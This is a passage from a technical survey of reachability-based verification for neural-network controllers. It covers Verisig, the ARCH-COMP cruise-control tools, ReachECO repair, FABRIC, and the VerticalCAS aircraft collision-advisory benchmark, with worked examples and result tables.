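The answer matters little in practice. Even for deep networks, an algorithm exists for a slightly relaxed question, in which every constraint is loosened by a chosen amount $\delta$. The tool dReach works this way, but in the experiments of Ivanov and colleagues it could not handle more than a few dozen variables. They instead used Flow\*, which has no such guarantee but handled a few hundred. All these results also concern only the network, and the closed loop remains undecidable with a general nonlinear plant.

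### Mountain Car and a quadrotor

Mountain Car is a standard exercise in reinforcement learning, where a network learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. A car in a valley has to reach the top of the right-hand hill. Its position $p$ and velocity $v$ change in steps:

$$p_{k+1}=p_k+v_k,\qquad v_{k+1}=v_k+0.0015\,u_k-0.0025\cos(3p_k).$$

The command $u$ lies between −1 and 1, so the engine changes the velocity by at most 0.0015 per step, while the slope can change it by up to 0.0025. The car must therefore back up the left hill first to gain momentum. Limits on position and velocity add mode switches, for example when the car hits the left end of the track. Because the plant moves in discrete steps, the only differential equations in the composed automaton come from the network.

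The car earns 100 points at the goal and loses $0.1u^2$ points per step. By the usual standard, a network solves the task if it averages at least 90 points over 100 random runs. Ivanov and colleagues proved the stronger statement that the car scores at least 90 from every starting position between −0.59 and −0.4. They split this range into twelve intervals because the network's behavior varies greatly with the starting position. In ten of them, the car reaches the goal within 100 steps, which guarantees a score of at least 90 because the car loses at most 10 points in 100 steps, even at full throttle.

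The proof failed for starts between −0.6 and −0.59. A run from −0.6 then scored 88, so the network caused the failure, not overapproximation in the computed sets. An average over random starts can easily hide such a case. Ivanov and colleagues suggest retraining the network on more runs from that end of the range.

The second network imitates a model predictive controller, which chooses each command by solving an optimization problem over the quadrotor's predicted motion. Solving it on board can take too long, but a network is quick to evaluate. The quadrotor follows a plan made of straight segments, and the six state variables are its position and velocity relative to the plan. The best strategy for this plant always sets each of pitch, roll and thrust to one of two extreme values, so the network only has to choose among eight commands.

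| | Mountain Car | Quadrotor |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden layers | 2 of 16 sigmoid neurons | 2 of 20 tanh neurons |
| Output | 1 tanh neuron | 8 linear neurons, one per command |
| Starting states in the proof | position −0.59 to −0.4, at rest | up to 5 cm from the plan along each of two axes, otherwise matching it |
| Property | reaches the goal with at least 90 points | stays within 0.32 m of the plan along each axis |
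| Horizon | at most 112 steps | 30 steps |
| Parts of the starting set | 12 | 16 |
| Run time per part | 465 to 1,424 seconds | 647 to 3,534 seconds |

The run times add up to about three hours for the car and seven and a half for the quadrotor. The quadrotor took longer mainly because its commands are discrete. When a set of states straddles the boundary between two commands, the tool has to follow both, and the number of paths can grow exponentially over the 30 steps.

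The limit of 0.32 metres keeps the quadrotor clear of the obstacles around its plan. The proof does not compare the network with the model predictive controller, so the network may choose a different command from the controller's at any step, as long as the quadrotor stays within the limit.

### Comparison with a piecewise linear method

A competing method for verifying networks alone also worked with sigmoids. It encloses each sigmoid between piecewise linear functions and adds a binary variable for every piece. The optimizer Gurobi then finds the smallest and largest outputs. Ivanov and colleagues implemented this method with roughly 100 pieces per sigmoid, which made its error similar to Verisig's. They ran both methods on networks trained for Mountain Car, with two to ten layers and 16 to 128 neurons per layer.

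The piecewise linear method was faster on small networks and on wide ones with few layers. Its run time grew exponentially with the number of layers, while Verisig's grew linearly because each added layer repeats the same kind of computation. Gurobi was also less predictable, finishing a nine-layer network much faster than an eight-layer one when both had 64 neurons per layer.

These experiments left out the plant because the rival method could not include it. They show that the automaton is a competitive way to bound the outputs of a deep network, but not whether verifying a closed-loop system requires the automaton.

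### From differential equations to polynomials

The differential equations were exact but slow to solve, because a tool had to follow every neuron through a unit of artificial time even though it kept only the end point. In the journal version, Ivanov and colleagues therefore replaced the equations with Taylor models, which Flow\* already used for the plant.

A Taylor model of a function consists of a polynomial $p$ and an error interval $I$, such that $f(x)$ always lies in $p(x)+I$ for $x$ in a given range. For the sigmoid with a weighted input between 1 and 3, a second-order expansion around the midpoint gives

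$$\sigma(z)\in 0.8808+0.1050\,(z-2)-0.0400\,(z-2)^2+[-0.007,\,0.007].$$

The error interval comes from Taylor's theorem and a bound on the third derivative, whose absolute value is at most 0.042 on this range. The polynomial is increasing here, so the output lies between about 0.729 and 0.953. The exact range is 0.731 to 0.953. Unlike the earlier calculation, this one doesn't require a differential equation.

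For each layer, Verisig applies the weights to the incoming Taylor models, bounds each neuron's input by an interval, expands the activation function around the interval's midpoint, and substitutes the polynomial for the neuron's input into this expansion. The command is then a polynomial in the starting state plus an error interval. In the toy system from the first section, the state is $x_0$ and the command is $-x_0/2$, so the next state is exactly $x_0/2$. This calculation excludes the impossible pair of state 1 and command 0.5, which spoiled the interval computation.

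This version still has modes for the layers, but no time passes in them, and all the computation happens in the jumps. The network is again a composition of functions, arranged along the edges of an automaton.

Most parts of the Mountain Car proof went from more than ten minutes to about half a minute. For a racing car, some parts went from more than a day to less than an hour. The speedup was smaller for the quadrotor, because its plant accounts for more of the computation and both versions treat the plant in the same way.

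The new version was also more precise, with a much smaller error interval on the network's output, even though it replaced exact equations with an approximation. Flow\* could only enclose the solutions of the exact equations, and it added a little error at each of many steps. A Taylor expansion introduces one new error per neuron, and a formula gives its bound. The new version also did better than the piecewise linear method as networks and input sets grew.

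Errors from earlier layers still grow as they pass through the network. In *Verisig 2.0*, Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues adapted two remedies from the analysis of plants. The first, preconditioning, deals with sets that lie at an angle to the axes. Suppose two inputs are always equal and lie between −1 and 1. The possible pairs form a diagonal line, but interval arithmetic encloses it in a square. Rotating the line by 45 degrees puts it along an axis, where the enclosing box fits it exactly. Verisig 2.0 chooses such a rotation at each layer from the linear terms of the polynomials.

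The second remedy, shrink wrapping, replaces a Taylor model that has a large error interval with a slightly larger set that has none. This immediately loses some precision, but later steps can track the whole set by its polynomials. The tool does this when the error exceeds both one millionth and 1% of the total range.

They compared the new tool with the previous Verisig and with ReachNN\*, which keeps the network as a function and fits polynomials to sampled outputs. The table gives some of the run times in seconds. The cart is the spring-mounted one from the first section, here with a sigmoid network. The quadrotor row covers one of the sixteen parts of the quadrotor's starting set, and the first Mountain Car row covers one of the twelve intervals.

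| System | Hidden layers × neurons | Verisig 2.0, 40 cores | Verisig 2.0, 1 core | Previous Verisig | ReachNN\* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | 2 × 16 | 48 | 52 | 33 | not applicable |
| Mountain Car | 2 × 200 | 1,241 | 4,311 | no proof | not applicable |
| Quadrotor | 2 × 20 | 636 | 697 | 703 | not applicable |
| Cart | 3 × 20 | 50 | 83 | 136 | 13,402 |
| Three-variable test system | 3 × 100 | 51 | 196 | 1,063 | 31 |

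Verisig 2.0 proved the property in 16 of the 17 combinations of system and network, and the previous Verisig in 11. ReachNN\* applied to 13 of them and proved the property in 9. Ivanov and colleagues report speed-ups of up to 21 times over the previous Verisig and 268 times over ReachNN\*, using 40 cores. On one core, the speed-ups in the same two cases are about 5 and 160 times. ReachNN\* ran on a graphics processor. The additional proofs matter more than the speed-ups, since the previous Verisig could not verify Mountain Car with a wider network.

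### Did nonlinear plants require the translation?

The objection in the 2018 preprint was correct about linear constraint solvers used alone, but it does not apply to a network method paired with a separate method for the plant. Dutta, Chen and Sankaranarayanan (2019) presented such a pairing at the same conference as Verisig. They approximate the network by a polynomial with an error bound, then use a Taylor model method to compute the motion of a continuous-time plant. Chen and Sankaranarayanan had also helped build Flow\*, the tool that Verisig uses.

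Later tools achieved more without translating the network into a hybrid automaton. In *Verification of Neural-Network Control Systems by Integrating Taylor Models and Zonotopes*, Schilling, Forets and Guadalupe use Taylor models for the plant and zonotopes for the network. A zonotope is the image of a cube under a linear map plus a shift, and the main difficulty is converting between Taylor models and zonotopes. Their method was the first to analyse all the problems of a 2021 tool competition. *POLAR-Express* (2023) also keeps the network as a function, and in its own comparison with six other tools it was the most efficient and gave the tightest sets.

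Verisig's first two case studies were not a strong test of the argument either. The quadrotor's equations contain the tangents of pitch and roll, but each angle takes only two values and stays constant between samples, so the acceleration is constant in each period and the plant is linear once the command is fixed. Mountain Car's only nonlinearity is one cosine in the formula for the next step.

The joint model also allowed hybrid plants, which neither ReachNN\* nor NNV (another tool that keeps the network as a function) accepted at the time, and it preserved the link between state and command. In a cruise-control test, Ivanov and colleagues found that NNV's reachable sets were two to three times as large as Verisig's by the end, although Verisig took 50 to 100% longer. They suspect that NNV loses precision each time it switches between its sets for the network and its sets for the plant.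 However, Taylor models can preserve the link between state and command without turning the network into an automaton.

Modelling a computation as a dynamical system remains useful for controllers that compute in repeated steps. In *Verification of Autonomous Systems with Optimal Controllers* (2026), Le, McCandless and colleagues, including Ivanov, study controllers that use gradient descent to adjust a list of future commands repeatedly and reduce a cost function. They model each adjustment as a transition of a digital system inside the physical one. The program actually carries out these steps, so the model needs no artificial time. One example balances a pole on a moving cart, with ten commands per second and eight adjustments per command, so a five-second horizon contains 400 adjustments.

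## Adaptive cruise control: the network as a function inside a reachability computation

A car with adaptive cruise control holds a set speed on an open road and slows down to keep its distance from a car ahead. The ARCH competition, a yearly comparison of tools that also supplied the spring-mounted cart example, includes a network for this job. All four tools that took part in 2026 keep the network as a function and compute reachable sets for the control loop around it, so they don't need the artificial time or extra modes that Verisig uses.

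### The benchmark

Sasaki and colleagues describe each car by its position $x$, speed $v$ and acceleration $a$. The controlled car is called "ego", and both cars obey the same equations:

$$\dot x_i=v_i,\qquad \dot v_i=a_i,\qquad \dot a_i=-2a_i+2c_i-0.0001\,v_i^2,\qquad i\in\{\text{lead},\text{ego}\}.$$

Here $c_i$ is the commanded acceleration. The actual acceleration follows it with a delay of roughly half a second, and the last term models a small air drag.

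The network has five layers of 20 neurons. Its inputs are the set speed (30 m/s), the desired time gap (1.4 seconds), the car's own speed, the distance $D=x_{\text{lead}}-x_{\text{ego}}$ and the relative speed. It outputs a new value of $c_{\text{ego}}$ every 0.1 seconds. As a hybrid automaton, the system has a single mode with six differential equations, and a reset that calls the network as a function.

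At the start, the lead car is at a position between 90 and 110 metres and drives at 32 to 32.2 m/s. The ego car is between 10 and 11 metres and drives at 30 to 30.2 m/s. Neither is accelerating. Then the lead car brakes with $c_{\text{lead}}=-2$. For the next 5 seconds, or 50 control periods, the distance must satisfy

$$D\ \ge\ 10+1.4\,v_{\text{ego}}.$$

This is a system-level property, and it is stricter than the absence of a collision. At 30 m/s it demands 52 metres.

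It is also a mild test. The distance starts at 79 metres or more, and the lead car is faster at first. Even if the ego car held its speed at 30.2 m/s instead of following its network, the distance after 5 seconds would be about 67 metres in the worst case, 15 metres more than required. The hard part for a tool is keeping its computed sets small enough to show that the distance stays safe.

### One control step

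In each period, a tool first computes a set that contains every output the network can produce on the current set of states. In the first period, the ego car's speed is between 30 and 30.2 m/s, the distance is between 79 and 100 metres, and the relative speed is between 1.8 and 2.2 m/s.

The tool needs two sets for the plant's motion over the next 0.1 seconds. The end set contains the possible states at the next sample, and the next period starts from it. The tube contains every state the plant can pass through on the way. The tool checks the tube against the requirement because two cars can come too close between samples and be far enough apart again at the next one. If none of the tubes from the 50 rounds contains a violation, the proof is complete.

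### Keeping state and command together

The analysis can lose precision when it passes the network's output to the plant. In the toy system from the first section, with next state $x+u$ and command $u=-x/2$, using separate intervals for state and command allows pairs that never occur. For $x$ between 0 and 1, these intervals put the next state between −0.5 and 1, while substituting the formula gives $x/2$, which lies between 0 and 0.5. In the cruise-control system, the corresponding mistake combines the smallest distance to the lead car with the gentle command that the network gives at the largest distance.

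Substitution is this easy only if one formula describes the network on the whole set. The two-neuron network from the second section needs two formulas for $x$ between 0 and 2, since its output is $-x/2$ up to $x=1$ and $-\tfrac12$ after that. Two parallel lines enclose both pieces:

$$-\tfrac{x}{4}-\tfrac14\ \le\ u\ \le\ -\tfrac{x}{4}.$$

Adding $x$ to all three parts bounds the next state between $\tfrac34x-\tfrac14$ and $\tfrac34x$, and so between −0.25 and 1.5.

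A zonotope stores the same information with symbols that range from −1 to 1. Write the state as $x=1+s$. The command becomes $u=-\tfrac38-\tfrac14s+\tfrac18e$, where the new symbol $e$ stands for the approximation error. The next state is then

$$x+u=\tfrac58+\tfrac34s+\tfrac18e,$$

with the same bounds as before. The symbol $s$ appears in both the state and the command, so part of it cancels. If the tool renamed it in the command, nothing would cancel.

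A polynomial zonotope also allows powers and products of symbols, so it can approximate the network's output with a parabola, which follows the bend better than a line does. The next state is then $\tfrac12+\tfrac34s+\tfrac14s^2$ plus an error between 0 and $\tfrac1{16}$.

| Enclosure of the command | Bounds on the next state |
|---|---|
| Interval, separate from the state | −0.5 to 2 |
| Parallel lines, or a zonotope with a shared symbol | −0.25 to 1.5 |
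| Parabola, or a polynomial zonotope | 0 to 1.5625 |
| Exact | 0 to 1.5 |

The four tools implement this idea differently. CORA encloses the output of each network layer in turn with polynomial zonotopes and passes the result to its methods for linear and nonlinear plants. It can also refine the approximation of individual neurons automatically when the enclosure is too loose.

CROWN-Reach uses the network verifier CROWN to bound the network's output between linear functions of its input. For the plant, it uses Taylor models from Flow\*, the program Verisig also relies on. It combines the linear bounds with the Taylor models symbolically, so the command remains an expression in the state. If the result is too loose, CROWN-Reach splits the starting set and processes the parts in parallel.

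JuliaReach uses the method of Schilling and colleagues, with Taylor models for the plant and zonotopes for the network. A zonotope has only linear terms, so converting a Taylor model to a zonotope moves the higher-order terms into an error term and can also lose dependencies between variables.

immrax replaces the system with a larger one, called an embedding system, whose variables are bounds on the original variables. One simulated run of the embedding system then encloses all runs of the original. Take the plant $\dot x=u$ with $u=-x/2$ applied continuously, and let $l$ and $r$ be the lower and upper bounds on $x$. If the command stays linked to the state, the bounds obey $\dot l=-l/2$ and $\dot r=-r/2$, and an interval of width 1 shrinks to 0.37 in two seconds. If the link is lost, the lower bound has to allow for the most negative command, so $\dot l=-r/2$ and $\dot r=-l/2$. The width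 then grows to 2.72. For cruise control, immrax used interval bounds together with CROWN's linear bounds on the network.

### Results in 2025 and 2026

All four tools proved the cruise-control requirement in 2026, as did all five tools in 2025 (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report*, 2025). Both competitions used the same twelve benchmarks and the same type of machine. Some benchmarks have several instances, with different networks or starting conditions. The last three columns count the instances that each tool listed in 2026.

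| Tool | Cruise control 2026 (s) | Cruise control 2025 (s) | Proved | Refuted | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORA | 3.18 | 3.09 | 14 | 7 | 2 |
| CROWN-Reach | 2.92 | 2.53 | 14 | 7 | 1 |
| JuliaReach | 0.49 | 0.64 | 11 | 4 | 2 |
| immrax | 0.12 | 0.07 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| NNV | absent | 26.75 | | | |

(For immrax, the table leaves out a sixth instance, attitude control, which Sasaki and colleagues list as refuted in their table and describe as verified in their text.)

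The organisers do not intend the competition as a ranking. The tools are written in different languages, which affects the run times, and their developers tune settings for each benchmark. The verdicts are more informative than the run times, and for the four returning tools they were the same in both years. JuliaReach became much faster on several harder problems after its developers reworked the Taylor-model libraries. On the cart with the one-second network, its time fell from 232 to 66 seconds.

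No tool was best on every problem. On a quadrotor with twelve state variables, CORA needed 33 seconds. CROWN-Reach split the starting set into 1,024 parts and took almost an hour, and JuliaReach succeeded only for a starting set one hundredth as wide. On a double pendulum, CORA reached no verdict, while CROWN-Reach found a proof in about a minute and JuliaReach in 14 minutes.

How a network was trained can affect verification as much as the choice of tool. In one benchmark, a robot has to reach a goal without touching an obstacle. The benchmark has two networks of the same size, one trained on single points and the other on sets of states. CORA verified the network trained on sets in 2.3 seconds and the one trained on points in 412 seconds. JuliaReach verified only the network trained on sets.

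Two benchmarks remain largely unsolved. For a pole balanced on a cart, only CORA found a proof, and only after shrinking the starting range of each variable to 40% of its original size. The network controlling the cart issues a command every 0.02 seconds, so a 10-second run has 500 control steps, and Sasaki and colleagues suspect that so many steps add too much excess. For a docking spacecraft, whose permitted speed depends on its distance from the target, no tool proved the full requirement. Sasaki and colleagues attribute this to the requirement being nonlinear. All the networks are small, with at most a thousand neurons and five hidden layers.

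None of the four tools translates the network into an automaton. Verisig, which does, took part in earlier years, but Sasaki and colleagues do not say why it is absent, so its absence is not evidence against the translation.

### A proof about a different loop

The 0.12-second time for immrax is not comparable with the others because immrax replaces sample-and-hold with continuous feedback and so proves that a different closed loop meets the requirement.

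Such a difference can determine whether a system is stable. For example, with the plant $\dot x=u$ and the controller $u=-25x$, the state decays quickly to zero under continuous feedback. With a sampling period of 0.1 seconds, each step turns $x$ into $x-2.5x=-1.5x$, so its magnitude grows without limit.

In the competition's single-pendulum benchmark, the angle must lie between 0 and 1 from half a second onward. CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach proved this for the sampled network, which issues a command every 0.05 seconds. With continuous feedback, immrax found a run that was still outside this range after half a second. Both verdicts can be correct, because they are about different systems. For cruise control all the verdicts agree, but immrax's proof again assumes continuous feedback, so applying it to the sampled car requires a further argument about the effect of the 0.1-second delay.

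### Five seconds or for ever

Most guarantees of this kind are bounded in time. If a tool computes one period after another, its proof covers only the periods it has computed, and its approximation errors compound from each period to the next.

A proof that covers only 5 seconds can't distinguish a good cruise controller from no controller at all. A car that holds its speed regardless of its network's output also passes the 5-second test, but it would violate the required distance after about 6.6 seconds.

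GoTube, a participant in 2024, has another way to avoid accumulating errors. According to *ARCH-COMP24 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2024), it encloses the runs by solving optimization problems over the whole horizon, so no error carries over from one time step to the next. However, the enclosure is correct only with a chosen level of confidence, and the horizon is still finite.

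Let $X_k$ be the computed reachable set at sample $k$. If $X_{k+1}$ lies inside $X_k$, then $X_k$ is an invariant at the sampling times, which the tool has found without anyone having to guess it. If all tubes up to this point are also safe, the system is safe at all times.

Whether this happens depends on the link between state and command. In the toy system, the joint calculation passes this test after one step. Separate intervals never pass it because their bounds keep growing.

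The competition's scenario cannot have such a guarantee in its present form. The positions of both cars increase as long as they drive forward, so their reachable sets never settle. One could use the distance between the cars instead, but the lead car would still be braking. In the model it stops after about 16 seconds and then drives backward.

### Repair after a failed proof

A different cruise-control model does allow a proof for unlimited time. Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026), in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, use only the distance $p$ and the relative speed $v$, which is negative when the cars approach each other. The lead car keeps a constant speed, and the controller sets the relative acceleration $a$ every 0.1 seconds:

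$$p^+=p+0.1\,v+0.005\,a,\qquad v^+=v+0.1\,a,\qquad -100\le a\le 100.$$

The requirement is $p>0$ at all times, including between samples. Suppose the cars are 15 centimetres apart and closing at 6 m/s, and the controller brakes fully. At the next sample they are 5 centimetres apart, but the formula for the motion between samples gives a gap of −3 centimetres after 0.06 seconds. The collision therefore appears in the tube but not in the states at the sample times.

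The controllers also differ in that they are trained networks of small lookup tables instead of layers of weights and activation functions. They divide the state space into finitely many box-shaped cells and give every state in a cell the same command. The tool splits each set along the cell boundaries, so the command on each piece is a single known number. It therefore does not have to approximate the controller, and the only over-approximation comes from the plant and from merging pieces to save time.

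Their method, ReachECO, also uses a failed proof to repair the controller. The name refers to engineering change orders, which are small corrections to a finished circuit. The dangerous command may have come several steps before the violation. Suppose a car is 3.4 metres behind the lead car, closing at 20 m/s, and the controller does not brake. At the next sample the distance is 1.4 metres. The cars have not yet collided, but even full braking from that point leads to a distance of −0.1 metres one period later. Full braking at 3.4 metres would have avoided the collision.

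ReachECO therefore works backward from a failure:

1. It computes reachable sets forward until a tube contains an unsafe state, or an end set contains a state already known to be lost.
2. It looks for other commands at that step that keep the system safe. If there are none, it goes back one step and looks for commands that keep the system safe for one step longer.
3. A constraint solver chooses one command for each affected cell, so that the choices fit together across all failures found so far.
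4. ReachECO changes those cells and repeats the verification from the earliest step that the change affects.

The process must end because finitely many cells and commands allow only finitely many controllers. ReachECO may end without finding a repair, but any controller it returns has passed the full verification.

Kresse and colleagues trained five cruise controllers and simulated each one 1,000 times. They crashed in 12 to 33% of runs. ReachECO repaired all five, and for each one the reachable set stopped growing within 200 control steps, which proves safety for unlimited time. The starting states included about 96% of the states from which a car closing in from less than 100 metres can still avoid a crash. The average reward in simulation also rose from 2,434 to 3,861.

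In this model, full braking avoids a collision exactly when $p>v^2/200$, so the set of lost states is known. The next table compares ReachECO with other repair methods, some of which need this set as an input. The times include verification only when the repaired controller passed it.

| Repair method | Needs the set of lost states | Time (s) | States with a changed command | Proved safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
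| ReachECO | yes | 2 | 8.2% | yes |
| ReachECO, repairing only with full braking | no | 19 | 12.6% | yes |
| Retraining on failures found by BBReach | yes | 25 | 96.9% | yes |
| Retraining on failures found by NCubeV | yes | 1,760 | 47.8% | yes |
| Local patches by REASSURE | yes | 88 | 1.2% | no |
| Retraining with STLGym | no | 47 | 41.4% | no |

REASSURE changed the fewest states, but the verifier did not support the patched network. The comparison is also uneven because REASSURE started from a ReLU network that crashed less often than most of the lookup-table controllers.

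ReachECO can compute lost states itself, which avoids much of the search. For distances up to 30 metres, a repair took 163 seconds on average without this step and 29 seconds with it. It took 3 seconds when ReachECO started with the exact set of lost states.

The main weakness of the cruise-control result is its plant model, which uses a relative acceleration of 100 m/s². This is about ten times gravitational acceleration and far beyond what an ordinary car's brakes can achieve. A car closing at 20 m/s needs 2 metres to stop in this model, but about 20 metres at a more realistic 10 m/s². The proof is correct for the model's equations, but the controller would need to be retrained and reverified with realistic brakes.

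Kresse and colleagues also studied the docking spacecraft, with a larger starting region than the competition's and a horizon that lasts until the spacecraft has docked, more than 850 control steps. They obtained proofs for three controllers in 15 to 65 minutes. One needed no repair, one needed changes in 5 cells, and one needed changes in 3,309 cells, less than a thousandth of a percent of the total. This does not solve the competition's benchmark, because the benchmark specifies the network, a conventional one with weights and tanh activations.

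A third example shows a drawback of repairing whatever fails verification. A controller steered a simulated car past two obstacles in 1,000 runs without a violation, but the proof failed at the third step. ReachECO changed 39 cells in 42 seconds, and the proof then succeeded. Simulated runs rarely visited some of the changed regions. The original controller may have had a rare fault there, or the computed sets may have been too large, in which case ReachECO changed a controller that was already safe.

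### Computing from both ends

If the computed sets grow too large toward the end of the horizon, a tool can replace the last forward steps with backward ones. The FABRIC strategy of Akinwande and colleagues splits a horizon of $T$ steps into $F$ forward steps from the starting states and $B$ backward steps from the goal or the unsafe set.

Proving that the system reaches a goal requires the forward set after $F$ steps to lie inside a set of states that are guaranteed to reach the goal in $B$ more steps. Suppose the toy system, which halves its state at every step, has to come within 0.1 of zero. Any state within 0.4 of zero does so in two steps. If the system starts between −1 and 1, it is within 0.25 of zero after two forward steps, so it is at the goal after four. Proving that the system avoids an unsafe set requires every forward set to be free of unsafe states, and the last one must also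 contain no state that may become unsafe within the remaining $B$ steps.

Computing backward through a network is the harder part because many inputs can lead to the same output. For the goal, the most successful method tested computes a box that contains all candidate states. It then samples points from this box, keeps those that reach the target and fits a smaller box among them. Sampling doesn't establish whether the points in between also reach the target, so a forward computation checks the whole smaller box.

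Backward steps cost more than forward steps, so Akinwande and colleagues used few of them: 5 of 20 for the cart, 3 of 50 for a simple car model called the unicycle, and 2 of 10 for the attitude of a rigid body. They trained networks in three sizes for each system. These are the times in seconds for the largest:

| System | Forward only, both properties | FABRIC, reaching the goal | FABRIC, avoiding unsafe states |
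|---|---|---|---|
| Cart | 3.3 | 16.7 | 8.9 |
| Unicycle | 2,928 | 385 | 409 |
| Attitude control | 7,223 | 10,659 | 4,182 |

One forward run settles both properties, so its time should be compared with the sum of the two FABRIC times. By that measure, FABRIC was 2.2 to 3.7 times as fast on the unicycle, depending on network size, but took about eight times as long on the cart and about twice as long on attitude control. On attitude control, FABRIC was still faster for proving only that the system avoids the unsafe states.

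No one has yet tried FABRIC on cruise control. It works with ReLU networks and describes the system by a formula for the next state. Its proofs therefore do not cover the motion between samples, which the competition's cruise-control requirement includes.

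## Aircraft collision advisories: nine networks and a remembered advisory

The cruise controller is a single network that always gives the same command for the same measurements. VerticalCAS, an experimental system that warns a pilot about an approaching aircraft, has nine networks and stores its last advisory. Two encounters with identical positions and speeds can therefore produce different advisories.

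In *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Julian and Kochenderfer (2019) built VerticalCAS as an open-source stand-in for ACAS X, a family of collision avoidance systems that was partly unpublished at the time. ACAS X looks up its advisories in very large tables. For VerticalCAS, Julian and Kochenderfer computed a table of scores for every advisory in 36.4 million states, then trained networks to approximate it. This cut the storage from 1.22 gigabytes to 103 kilobytes. The networks pick the same advisory as the table 94.9% of the time, so evidence that the table is safe does not automatically apply to the networks.

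Researchers still use this design. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) also uses nine networks, with the intruder's climb rate as an extra input. *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (2026) defines the range of inputs that the data for such a system should cover. It leaves out the previous advisory for simplicity, so it does not specify which of the nine networks is in use.

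### The encounter and the pilot

The aircraft that carries the system is called the ownship, and the other one is the intruder. In the competition's version, which Sasaki and colleagues describe, the intruder flies level and the state has four parts:

- $h$, the intruder's altitude relative to the ownship in feet, which is negative when the intruder is below;
- $v$, the ownship's climb rate in feet per second;
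- $\tau$, the number of seconds until the aircraft lose their horizontal separation;
- the previous advisory.

Every second, the previous advisory selects one of the nine networks. The network takes $h$, $v$ and $\tau$ as inputs, and the highest of its nine outputs determines the next advisory. The pilot then chooses an acceleration $a$ that the advisory permits, where $g$ is 32.2 ft/s²:

| Advisory | Accelerations the pilot may choose |
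|---|---|
| Clear of conflict | $-g/8$, $0$ or $g/8$ |
| Do not climb; descend at 1,500 or more | $-g/3$, $-7g/24$ or $-g/4$ |
| Do not descend; climb at 1,500 or more | $g/4$, $7g/24$ or $g/3$ |
| Strengthen descent to 1,500 or to 2,500 | $-g/3$ |
| Strengthen climb to 1,500 or to 2,500 | $g/3$ |

If an advisory other than "clear of conflict" repeats and the ownship already complies with it, the acceleration is zero. The climb rates in the table are in feet per minute, so 1,500 means 25 feet per second. (Sasaki and colleagues print feet per second, which would have the ownship climbing faster than sound.) One second later, the state is

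$$h^+=h-v-\tfrac12a,\qquad v^+=v+a,\qquad \tau^+=\tau-1.$$

A near mid-air collision means that the aircraft are less than 100 feet apart vertically and less than 500 feet apart horizontally.

### An automaton with nine modes

As a hybrid automaton, VerticalCAS has one mode for each advisory. The flow is the same in all nine modes: $\dot h=-v$, $\dot v=a$, $\dot a=0$ and $\dot\tau=-1$, plus a clock that triggers a switch every second. The modes differ in their guards. The switch from advisory $i$ to advisory $j$ is open when output $j$ of network $N_i$ is the largest:

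$$N_i(h,v,\tau)_j\ \ge\ N_i(h,v,\tau)_k\qquad\text{for all }k.$$

This gives 81 switches, nine of which lead from a mode back to itself. Each switch restarts the clock and resets $a$ to any value that the new advisory permits, so the automaton can evolve in several ways from the same state.

The networks are still functions, but here they appear in the guards, whereas the cruise controller's network appeared in a reset. Because ReLU networks are piecewise affine, one could replace each guard with a list of flat-sided regions. One could also combine the nine networks into a single function of the geometry and the previous advisory, but its output would be part of its next input, so the system would still need a memory outside the function.

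### Two steps toward the intruder

Suppose the ownship is 129 feet above the intruder and descending at 22.5 feet per second, with 25 seconds left and "clear of conflict" as the previous advisory. The network for "clear of conflict" selects "climb at 1,500 or more". The pilot responds with the weakest permitted acceleration, $g/4=8.05$ ft/s², and after one second

$$h=-129+22.5-4.025=-110.525,\qquad v=-22.5+8.05=-14.45,\qquad \tau=24.$$

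The system is now in the mode "climb at 1,500 or more", so a different network receives these three numbers. It selects the same advisory again. With the same response from the pilot,

$$h=-110.525+14.45-4.025=-100.1,\qquad v=-14.45+8.05=-6.4,\qquad \tau=23.$$

The ownship is still descending, and one more step of the same kind leaves it 97.7 feet above the intruder. VenMAS, a verification tool that took part in earlier years of the competition, found this run.

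If the pilot instead chooses the middle acceleration each time, the vertical distances after one, two and three seconds are 111.2, 102.8 and 103.8 feet. Under the same advisories, whether the ownship stays more than 100 feet away depends on which accelerations the pilot chooses.

### Results from 2026

The competition requires a vertical distance of more than 100 feet after each of the first ten seconds, whatever accelerations the pilot chooses. The ownship starts between 129 and 133 feet above the intruder, at one of four rates of descent. Some tools cannot efficiently follow every choice, so the rules let them use one acceleration per step, either the middle value or the one that brings the ownship closest to the intruder.

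| Initial climb rate (ft/s) | Middle acceleration | Worst acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| −19.5 | proved | proved |
| −22.5 | proved | refuted |
| −25.5 | refuted | refuted |
| −28.5 | refuted | refuted |

CORA and CROWN-Reach reached these verdicts in less than 0.4 seconds per case. JuliaReach tried only the middle acceleration and reached the same verdicts. CORA and JuliaReach needed custom algorithms because neither supports a controller with several networks.

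No choice of advisories could meet the requirement from the starting states in the last two rows, so those refutations do not measure the quality of the networks. Starting 129 feet above the intruder and descending at 25.5 feet per second, the ownship would be 78 feet above it after two seconds without acceleration. The strongest climb that any advisory permits adds 21.5 feet, and the resulting 99.5 feet still does not meet the requirement. The faster descent leaves the ownship even lower.

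At −22.5, the networks do affect the outcome. If the system had strengthened its advisory after the first second, the pilot would have had to accelerate at $g/3$, and the distance would have stayed above 101 feet.

Even this failure is not a near mid-air collision. It occurs 22 seconds before the aircraft lose horizontal separation, and by then the ownship has begun to climb. The requirement applies the vertical limit from the first second and ignores the horizontal distance.

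The proofs also don't cover the full requirement. Choosing among three accelerations in each of ten seconds gives up to $3^{10}=59{,}049$ series, and the tools followed two of them. Checking only the worst acceleration at each step would be enough if the series of advisories were fixed, but a different acceleration leads to a different state, where the network may issue a different advisory. VenMAS had already produced a proof for the slowest descent that covers every combination of the three accelerations.

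### Some choice and every choice

VenMAS can check two kinds of statement about the pilot: that every series of choices avoids the intruder, and that some series does. Let $S$ contain the states with $|h|>100$, and let $\text{next}(s)$ contain the states that can follow $s$, one for each permitted acceleration. Then define

$$A_0=E_0=S,\qquad A_{k+1}=\{s\in S:\text{next}(s)\subseteq A_k\},\qquad E_{k+1}=\{s\in S:\text{next}(s)\cap E_k\neq\emptyset\}.$$

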